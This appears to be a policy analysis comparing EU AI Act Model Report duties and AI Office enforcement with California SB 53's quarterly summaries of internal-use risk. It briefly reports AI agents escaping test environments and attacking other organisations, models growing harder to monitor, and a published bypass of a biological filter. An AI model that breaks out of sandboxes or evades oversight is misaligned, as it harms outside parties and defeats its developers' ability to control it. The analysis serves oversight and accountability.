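| 1 February 2027 | The model goes on sale in the EU | The full Model Report, or an interim one if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith |
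| 22 February | 15 business days have passed | The full report, if the company sent an interim one |
| 1 March | Researchers publish a way past the biological filter, which is a condition the developer listed under 7.2 | An updated report within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| 15 March | The developer repairs the filter and confirms the updated report | Access for the AI Office by 22 March |
| 26 April | The developer finishes assessing a new tool that lets the model plan laboratory experiments, and confirms the updated report | Access for the AI Office by 3 May; the tool can go live on 27 April |
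| 3 November | Six months have passed since the AI Office received the last update | Another update, unless an exception applies |
| 17 January 2028 | The company launches a more capable model | A separate Model Report, unless one report covers both models |
| 1 February 2028 | One year has passed since the first launch | An assessment of the company's framework |

The developer completed its April update before the tool went live, as required. But the AI Office may not see the update until six days later, because the five business days start when the developer confirms it.

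The November date assumes that each update starts a new six-month period, which seems the natural reading, though the Code does not say so explicitly. Suppose that on 3 November the company plans to launch its next model on 22 November. It can skip the update because the launch is less than a month away. If it then postpones the launch to January, the reason for skipping the update no longer applies, but the Code sets no new deadline. A company acting in good faith would send the update promptly, but a less careful one could keep delaying it by repeatedly expecting to launch within a month.

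Once the new model is on sale, the old one may no longer count as one of the developer's most capable models. If so, the half-yearly updates to its report would end, even if millions of people still used the old model. The developer would still have to update the report if, for example, someone found another way past the filter.

### The dispute over six-monthly reports

Companies objected to reporting every six months while the experts were still drafting the Code. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that reporting this often on whether a company followed its framework, and whether the framework was adequate, would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources towards producing redundant documentation". It said companies should update their Model Reports only after "major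 shifts in a model's risk profile". A second unsigned paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, complained that reports every six months would keep "essential personnel away from core business".

The concern about safety staff deserves more weight than the one about core business, because regulation ordinarily takes some effort away from core business. The people who understand a model's dangers well enough to write about them are often the ones who test it and build its safeguards. If nothing has changed since the first report, the AI Office learns little from a second one, which still takes up these employees' time. Neither paper estimated how many hours the reports would take, though, so it is hard to tell how seriously they would have diverted staff from safety work.

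The objection concerned the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which was much more demanding than the final text in some respects.

| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the framework and whether the company follows it | Every six months | Every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think that something is wrong |
| Reassessing the risks of a model on sale | At least every six months for every model with systemic risk | Fully every six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions; otherwise when the justification is undermined |
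| Targets for repeating tests | All tests relevant to the highest risk tier and half of those for lower tiers, every six months | None |
| Updating the Model Report | No fixed interval in the commitment on Model Reports | Every six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions; otherwise when the justification is undermined |

Companies got much of what they wanted. The drafters doubled the interval between framework checks. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already dropped the numerical targets and, in its words, "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The final text also lets a developer reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, which addresses much of the complaint about redundant documents.

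But the companies did not get rid of the six-month interval, which the drafters moved from the framework to the Model Report. It applies there even without a major shift in risk. A developer must update its report between scheduled dates only after a material change, but it can use the first exception to the half-yearly update only if there has been no change at all. This difference is probably the best argument for a fixed schedule. A company could make ten small adjustments to a model in six months, reasonably consider each immaterial, and end up with a much riskier model. The half-yearly update requires it to look at them together.

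Six months is also a long time for a safeguard to stay broken, and annual reports would make a decline in refusals like Grok 4.7's even easier to miss. The compromise in the final Code therefore seems reasonable, and its weakness is more likely to be overly generous exceptions than overly frequent reports. On the day the Commission published the Code, however, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) complained that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

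The first draft required a Model Report to match the internal documents a company used to decide on a release. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then require strict approval for any employee research on systemic risks. Kolt and colleagues had raised a similar worry about testing. The drafters dropped the requirement and asked instead for the reasoning behind the decision. This protects frank discussion inside companies, but makes it easier for a company to give the AI Office a tidier argument than the one its managers relied on.

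### Guidance in 2026

In September 2026 the European Commission still offered the July 2025 text of the Code, and it appears to have issued no template for Model Reports since publishing that text. It did publish a template for serious-incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

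The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets and provides a checklist for Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It may help an official understand who approved a release, but it does not specify the format of the Model Report.

Reports are hard to compare because they have no common format. GovAI finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, use different baselines, so both could describe a model's biological risk as "moderate" and mean different things.

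GovAI wants developers to use a standard format to report how much a model helps someone create a biological threat, and to include tests of how well their safeguards withstand misuse. It also wants them to assess trusted-access programmes, in which approved users get a version with fewer restrictions. Measure 7.1 already requires developers to describe each version, but GovAI finds that these programmes receive less consistent attention than ordinary public release.

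Developers could adopt many of these recommendations now, but others depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years. The first review should therefore come by the summer of 2027.

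## How the European AI Office can judge a Model Report

In every Model Report, the developer has to argue that the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria it chooses itself. Neither the AI Act nor the Code of Practice sets a maximum level of risk. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to question a developer, test its model and, in the extreme case, have the model taken off the market. But its officials still need a standard for judging whether a safeguard is inadequate.

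### The developer's own test

Signatories of the Code agree in Commitment 4, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, to specify acceptance criteria for systemic risk, determine whether each model meets them, and use the result to decide whether to proceed.

Measure 4.1 covers the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, the developer defines a series of risk tiers. Samwald and colleagues require these tiers to be measurable and to depend on what the model can do, though a developer may also consider the model's tendencies or an estimate of the harm. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance what would count as worse. The developer explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies the method. When it applies the method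 to a particular model, it adds a safety margin, which it must also explain in the Model Report.

A developer might define three risk tiers for biological weapons. In the lowest tier, the model helps a novice no more than a search engine would. In the middle tier, it helps someone with a biology degree make a known pathogen, and in the top tier, it helps an expert make a more dangerous one. The developer might accept a middle-tier model only with filters that stop 99% of hazardous requests, and decide that no current safeguards of its own would make a top-tier model acceptable.

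Under Measure 4.2, a developer may develop, use or sell a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess the risks again. Because the rule covers use as well as sale, a company can't keep an unacceptable model for its own staff. The prohibition is firm, but whether it applies depends on the developer's own criteria for acceptable risk.

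### What is left for the Office to judge

An official who reads this developer's report might suspect that the model is more capable than the tests showed and belongs in the top tier, or that the 99% figure comes from a test with unusually easy prompts. Better tests can resolve both doubts. But an official who accepts every number in the report might still think it reckless to let one hazardous request in a hundred through. That disagreement is about how much risk Europeans should have to bear, so more testing would not resolve it.

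The Office doesn't have to accept the developer's answer, because the Code requires tiers and safety margins to be appropriate and officials can argue that a particular choice isn't. Sources disagree about how much signing the Code protects a developer. CSET describes a presumption of conformity, while the Future of Life Institute holds that codes of practice provide none. The Institute's reading fits the Act better, because the Act gives that presumption only to companies that follow harmonised European standards.

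Signatories get a practical advantage. The Commission has stated in its guidelines that, for signatories, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". If a signatory has lax criteria, the Commission could end up checking only whether the signatory applied them correctly.

### The powers in order of severity

**Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs. Signatories already hand over their Model Reports, so with them this power is most useful for getting the material behind a report, such as the full set of prompts from a filter test or the instructions given to the people who graded the answers. Developers outside the Code should expect more requests, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

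Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model if the documents don't settle whether its developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Scientific Panel. The Commission announced the appointment of the panel's 60 independent experts in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). A simple majority of the panel can issue a warning. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

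The Commission can request access to the model through its API or by other means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to evaluate it. The experts could run their own hazardous prompts through the filters to check the developer's 99% figure, so the Office would no longer depend on the developer's own measurements.

**Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require a developer to comply with its obligations, to add mitigations, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can demand mitigations only if an evaluation of the model under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". This high threshold is probably the closest the Act comes to a standard of adequacy. It does not depend on the developer's tiers, so the Commission could demand a better filter from a company that had kept every promise in its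 framework.

Before it demands anything, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, which resolves an investigation without a formal finding that the company broke the rules. A developer might promise, for instance, to stop 99.9% of hazardous requests and to prove it every month. A few binding commitments like this would give the Office concrete examples of what it considers enough, which it now lacks.

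On 11 September 2026 the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the most severe measure, telling reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, so the maximum can be a larger share of turnover for small companies.

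The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules on these models, for failing to answer a request properly, for refusing access to a model, or for ignoring a corrective measure. Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to all four grounds, as the Future of Life Institute also reports, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for withheld information and refused access.

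The Commission would have a fairly simple case against a developer that sends misleading answers or shuts out the Office's testers. Fining a developer for an honest but lax threshold would be much harder, because the Commission would have to show that the threshold breached the duty to assess and mitigate risks, and the developer could ask the EU's courts to decide what that duty means.

### The first requests for information

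The Office began by requesting information under Article 91. Its letters of 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", and it asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, who represents AI companies before the Office.

Most of what is publicly known about the questions comes from Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the way models are used after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the security questions covered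 whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. She told Euractiv only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, and that the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). No Chinese developer of a leading model had signed the Code, so the Office may have no Model Report from these Chinese companies, and a binding request could be its main source of information.

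Much less is known about the replies. In December a Commission spokesperson said officials were "currently assessing the replies received from both OpenAI and Anthropic" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). These replies concern incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents at both companies got out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. Stanciuc dates the requests about the incidents to October, so these requests may be separate from the August letters.

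The Office has asked again when it found an answer inadequate. Both companies first sent documents about the incidents voluntarily, but Constantin cites a report that officials judged these insufficient and followed up with formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices since the incidents. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

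Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Fines would take longer if the Commission acts as it has with large online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The topics Virkkunen has described do not include the level of risk a developer accepts, although the full list of questions may. Security and monitoring are sensible places to start, since a company that doesn't know who can copy its model has a problem by any standard. But the requests do not yet show whether the Office would overrule a developer that answered every question fully and set its risk threshold too high.

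### Who decides what is acceptable

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that better access to developers will not solve this problem by itself. The Code lists the points at which a developer must disclose or justify something, but largely leaves the developer to decide what is relevant and how much justification is enough. Many of these decisions are judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive, or when to stop testing, even though they look technical.

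One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused in a test of its abilities, it might have been unable to help or only unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. This choice can decide the outcome of a test. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30, it scores 70% by OpenAI's method. It scores 57% if the testers leave refusals out, and 40% if they count them as failures. If the threshold for stronger safeguards were 60%, only OpenAI's method would trigger them.

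OpenAI made the cautious choice here and disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that the card presents this choice as part of the method, when it is a judgment about whether overestimating a dangerous ability is worse than missing one. Another developer could make the opposite choice and describe it in equally technical language.

OpenAI reports in the same card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, treating the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. More evaluators could measure the loss more precisely, but they could not determine how much is tolerable.

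Martino Lena's remaining example is about corporate discretion. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been in good faith, but a regulator should not have to rely on good faith. This is the weakest of the three examples as a criticism of the Code, because a signatory that does not use outside evaluators already has to show that it met one of the conditions for going without them.

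Martino Lena wants the next version of the Code to include a public taxonomy that the Office would own and maintain. The taxonomy would list the steps at which a developer must make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would record what they decided at each step and the principles behind the decision. Officials could then compare every company's method under a heading such as "scoring refusals" and ask why any outlier differed. The Office could build a first version from public documents.

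The taxonomy would not prescribe which choice developers should make. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards, and that such standards may be the wrong goal anyway because the technology changes so fast. For example, if the Code's drafters had required strict filters only for models that beat most human experts on virology tests, the rule would have applied to only a few models in early 2025. Now it might cover nearly every frontier model and no longer help officials identify the ones that need the most attention.

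This argument works better against some standards than others. A required score on a named test may be useless within a year. A limit on the harm itself, such as the highest acceptable probability that a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, would not go out of date when models improve. But nobody can yet measure that probability well enough to enforce such a limit. In the meantime, the Office could set rules of method that change slowly, such as how to count refusals or which human baseline to use.

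A taxonomy would still be useful, because officials cannot write good rules about methods without knowing which ones companies use. But it could mislead them if every developer made the same careless choice, because that choice would look normal. Regulators therefore need to know whether a company's competitors are safe, as well as how the company differs from them.

In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and their co-signatories warned that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The Office would probably need both verification, to catch a developer that misreported its 57%, and the taxonomy, to help officials see why the figure wasn't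 70%.

### Staff

All of this takes people with rare skills. Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph, who considers the Office significantly under-resourced, says Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but they suggest the Office has roughly a quarter of the people it will need.

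Forty people can read Model Reports and send good questions, but they would struggle to run full evaluations of several developers' models at once, in fields as different as virology and cybersecurity, while each company releases new ones. The Office has added a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can call on the Scientific Panel, though most panel members have academic jobs.

The AI Office has also made it easier for others to point out problems. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may be the first to notice that a filter has stopped working, and an employee may be the only person who can reveal that a Model Report left something out.

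The Office can also ask how well a developer checks itself. The European Commission's October 2026 study of Commitment 8 distinguishes four responsibilities inside a company: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must assign all four in its framework and give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. An official could check whether the person who vouched for the biological safeguards was also responsible for launching the product on time. A clear division of duties makes it more likely that someone inside the company had the standing and the means to object, though it doesn't make a safeguard adequate.

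### Outside evaluators

The Office cannot test everything, so it will have to rely on evaluators that developers choose, and it is working out how to judge them. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's report on the workshop, evaluators should have expertise in the risk concerned and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial independence, which may be the hardest requirement to meet because developers usually pay for their own evaluations. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change.

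Officials could use a good score to decide how much weight to give an outside test attached to a Model Report. But even a highly qualified evaluator may have had only a week with the model and no access to the version without safeguards.

The Office is therefore also looking at embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. Some American developers have voluntarily begun to host such evaluators, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the Office invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027. The call asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and incident records, who should grade the evaluators, and on what grounds a developer may redact or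 delay their findings.

Evaluators with this access could see many of the choices that Martino Lena wants developers to disclose, including those nobody at the company thought to write down. They could also grow close to the staff they work with every day, and the Office has asked whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. It has not yet decided whether embedded evaluators would report to the Office, to the public or mainly to the company.

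## California's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use

Under California's SB 53, each large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from models used only by its own staff and software. The summaries are due every three months by default. The European AI Office, by contrast, gets its main report on a model when the model goes on sale.

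A developer may let a new model write code, run experiments or supervise other models, which may require access to the company's computers. If the model misused that access before release, a report due at release would come too late.

### From the California Report to SB 53

SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. The first, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to hire outside auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have let the state's Attorney General request unredacted copies of a developer's safety records.

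Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 also covers only the largest models, so it doesn't meet that objection. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in requiring much less of developers.

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, to lead a study of what the state should do. The resulting California Report of June 2025 endorsed no particular bill but set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models, and outside evaluators and whistleblowers would help to check it. Officials would learn what went wrong in practice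 from reports of harmful incidents.

Three weeks later, on 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who was behind both bills, added these ideas to SB 53 and announced the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom also describes SB 53 as having built on the report's recommendations.

Besides dropping the audits planned for 2030, legislators changed how developers would report risk from internal use. An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to disclose these risk assessments publicly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to address opponents' concerns.

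Confidentiality keeps sensitive details from thieves and rivals. It is also a reason to give officials more information than the public would have received, but under the final bill they get only a summary.

### Who reports, and what they publish

Only "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must submit the quarterly summary. A developer with less revenue is exempt, even if its unreleased model is the most capable in the world. Legislators originally set the threshold at $100 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation, and instead told the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027.

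A large developer must also publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists ten topics that the framework must address. These include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, and uses outsiders to assess whether the mitigations work. The developer must also describe how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

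The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It can choose who does the review, what counts as adequate, and what "extensively" means, since the Act doesn't define that word. If a framework defined extensive use as use by more than 1,000 employees, the developer could let 900 engineers work with a new model before anyone reviewed whether the safeguards were adequate.

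Every frontier developer also publishes a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, with facts such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and can put all of this in a system card.

A company must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party, unless the third party's main role is to help develop or evaluate the model. The company therefore does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, and the quarterly summary may be the only regular account of that model's risks that the state receives.

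| | Transparency report from a large developer | Quarterly summary |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A new or substantially modified model, at release | Internal use of any frontier model |
| Reader | The public | Staff of the Office of Emergency Services with a specific need to know |
| Required contents on risk | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken to fulfil the framework | A summary of any assessment |
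| Official duty to review it | None | None |

### What a developer has to send

SB 53 doesn't define "summary" or set a minimum length. Cal OES takes submissions through an online portal. Its public page about the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the wording of the duty and doesn't include a template.

A statement such as "We assessed the catastrophic risk from internal use of our models this quarter and concluded that it was low" probably wouldn't count as a summary of an assessment, because it leaves out how the developer reached its conclusion. But the Attorney General would have little in the Act to cite against it. A single page that named the models, the tests and the conclusion would probably comply, but an official couldn't tell from it whether the tests were any good.

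The developer probably doesn't have to describe its mitigations either. The law lists what large developers must put in a transparency report, including "other steps taken" under the framework, which would cover many mitigations. It has no such list for the quarterly summary. It also treats assessing a risk and mitigating it as separate topics in the framework, which suggests that an "assessment of catastrophic risk" need not describe safeguards.

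In practice, a developer would find it hard to leave the safeguards out entirely, because any serious assessment of the risk from an internal coding agent has to consider what the agent can access and who monitors it. But the developer could still write "with current controls, the risk is low" without describing the controls.

The words "any assessment" probably mean that a developer must summarise every assessment it makes, but a developer that makes none seems to have nothing to send. SB 53 does not itself require an assessment of internal use every quarter. That duty comes from the developer's own framework, and a developer that commits to one assessment a year could send no summary in three quarters out of four.

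The Act doesn't require a developer to confirm that it has nothing to send, so California officials who receive no summary cannot tell whether the developer had no assessments to summarise or ignored the law. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 rule was better on this point because it would have required companies that had reported before to confirm each quarter that nothing had changed.

If "any" means "every", the duty could also discourage informal research. An engineer who informally tests whether a model can evade its monitor has arguably made an assessment, and a cautious legal department might prefer that nobody write it down. The European drafters heard a similar warning about their first version of the Model Report. The California Legislature could have reduced this risk by asking for one regular assessment with set contents, regardless of what other tests staff had run.

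A developer can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the Office in writing. The change doesn't need the Office's approval. Six months might pass as reasonable, since it matches the European interval for updating Model Reports, but two years would be harder to defend when the default is three months.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. These bans should cover the quarterly summaries, because they aren't limited to published statements. For example, a company would probably violate the first ban if it called its risk low because of a monitor it had already switched off.

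Late amendments exempted a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption protects honest mistakes, which is sensible when nobody can measure these risks precisely. It also makes a claim such as "our safeguards are adequate" hard to challenge, because the Attorney General would have to show more than disagreement from other experts.

### What the state can do with a summary

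The Office of Emergency Services is California's disaster agency. The governor's proposed 2026–27 budget gave it 1,914 positions, about a third of them for managing grants and disaster funding, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It also oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose web page carries the reporting portal. The Office is a more obvious choice for receiving reports of emergencies than for judging whether a developer's tests would catch a deceptive model.

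SB 53 doesn't require the Office to make that judgement. The Office must review incident reports, but it has no duty to review the summaries. It also has no power under the Act to reject a summary, demand the full assessment behind it or test the model. Officials can ask a developer questions, but the Act doesn't require the developer to answer. By contrast, the European AI Office can fine a company that ignores a formal request for information.

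The Office also cannot fix the problem by writing a binding template. The Act lets it make rules only to recognise federal standards for incident reports as equivalent to California's, according to the codified section reproduced by Counsel Stack.

Enforcement belongs to the Attorney General, who alone can sue. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, if a large developer does any of the following:

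- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The European ceiling is 3% of turnover. Penalties for several violations could add up, so a developer that missed four quarterly summaries might owe $4 million. SB 53 forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but it sets no penalty for them if they do.

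The Attorney General may also have trouble getting the summaries, even though no one else can enforce their accuracy. The public can't obtain them under the California Public Records Act, and the Office must restrict access to people with a specific need to know. The California Legislature expressly allowed the Office to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but did not do the same for the summaries. The Office could reasonably argue that a lawyer investigating a suspected breach needs to see one. A developer could reply that legislators permitted sharing for the other reports and chose not to permit it for the summaries.

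Employees may therefore be the best check. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. An engineer who had read both the full assessment and the summary could report that the summary misrepresented the assessment. However, legislators removed contractors from this protection, and some people who test models may be contractors.

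### Summaries filed in 2026

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, so a developer on the default schedule could have sent three summaries by early October. None appears to be public. Neither the Office nor the developers appear to have disclosed how many summaries the Office has received, which companies sent them, or whether any company chose a different schedule.

This is unlikely to change soon. From January 2027 the Office must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but it does not have to cover the summaries. The Office could probably publish a count of the summaries without revealing anything sensitive. A count would at least show whether companies are submitting them, which is hard to find out otherwise.

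### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

There is more evidence about the public half of the system. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the allegations and the company's reply.

In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. The company committed to assessing each new model in four categories and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each, with mitigations that differ by tier. The categories match the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, so OpenAI may have written one framework to satisfy both sets of rules.

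OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier in any category. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. The omission drew attention because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

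OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

The complaint looks fairly strong, at least on loss of control. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, and their results. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but did not publish them, its reports look incomplete. If it never assigned them, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI's best answer is that the Preparedness assessments are the ones its framework promises, under another name. That could work for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the older policy covers, but it works much less well for a risk that the older policy leaves out.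 The missing tiers for manipulation probably matter less under the transparency report rules, because manipulation is not in itself a catastrophic risk under SB 53. OpenAI still promised to assess it, however.

Even if the Midas Project is right on every point, it has shown only that OpenAI failed a compliance check. OpenAI could have put Astra in tier two for loss of control, published the number and satisfied this part of the law even if its safeguards were too weak. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

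The Midas Project could make its case because it could compare OpenAI's framework with its system cards, which are both public. No outsider can compare a framework with a quarterly summary. If a developer promised to assess loss of control before using a model internally and then left that risk out of every summary, the mismatch could go unnoticed unless an official or an employee raised it.

### Carnegie's review of the law

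*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that SB 53 makes developers legally accountable for their own commitments but calls "mere transparency" insufficient. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues instead that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

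AEI's argument works well against writing today's test scores into law, but it is much weaker against giving the Office the power to ask follow-up questions, because that power would not go out of date as models improved.

The Carnegie Endowment published a longer assessment, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), on 10 November 2026. It defends the basic design of SB 53. Governments have to decide about AI before they have good evidence, and can err by acting too early or too late. SB 53 is meant to produce some of the missing evidence. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify their claims.

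That account describes the California Report's intentions well but is too generous to the Act, at least on internal use. The Office can read a company's claim about an internal model, but SB 53 gives it no means to verify the claim. Some of the writers also have a stake in the design. Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 study, and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the new report, was also a lead writer of the 2025 one. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and has to comply with it. These connections do not make the analysis wrong, and the writers do not treat the law as finished.

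Ziosi and colleagues find that California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. They expect these early decisions to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The decisions also matter outside California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

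The report recommends that California strengthen the network of people and organisations able to evaluate models, and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Better evaluators would help with the quarterly summaries only if they could see the underlying assessments. The Office has begun to gain expertise, since Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works there.

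They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate the research that produces their successors. Most of that work would take place inside a company, on models that outsiders may never use, so the quarterly summary is the obvious place to report it. But under the present text, a developer could automate nearly all of its research without reporting it to the Office, as long as it had not assessed the change as a catastrophic risk. Eight days after the Carnegie report, state officials recommended that California set baseline safety standards itself and require independent verification, including during development (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

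## The 2026 OpenAI security incident and what the reporting laws covered

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but state officials said that the attack fell below the threshold for a report. The EU's duty to report serious incidents had applied to new models for almost a year, but it is still unclear whether that duty covered the attack.

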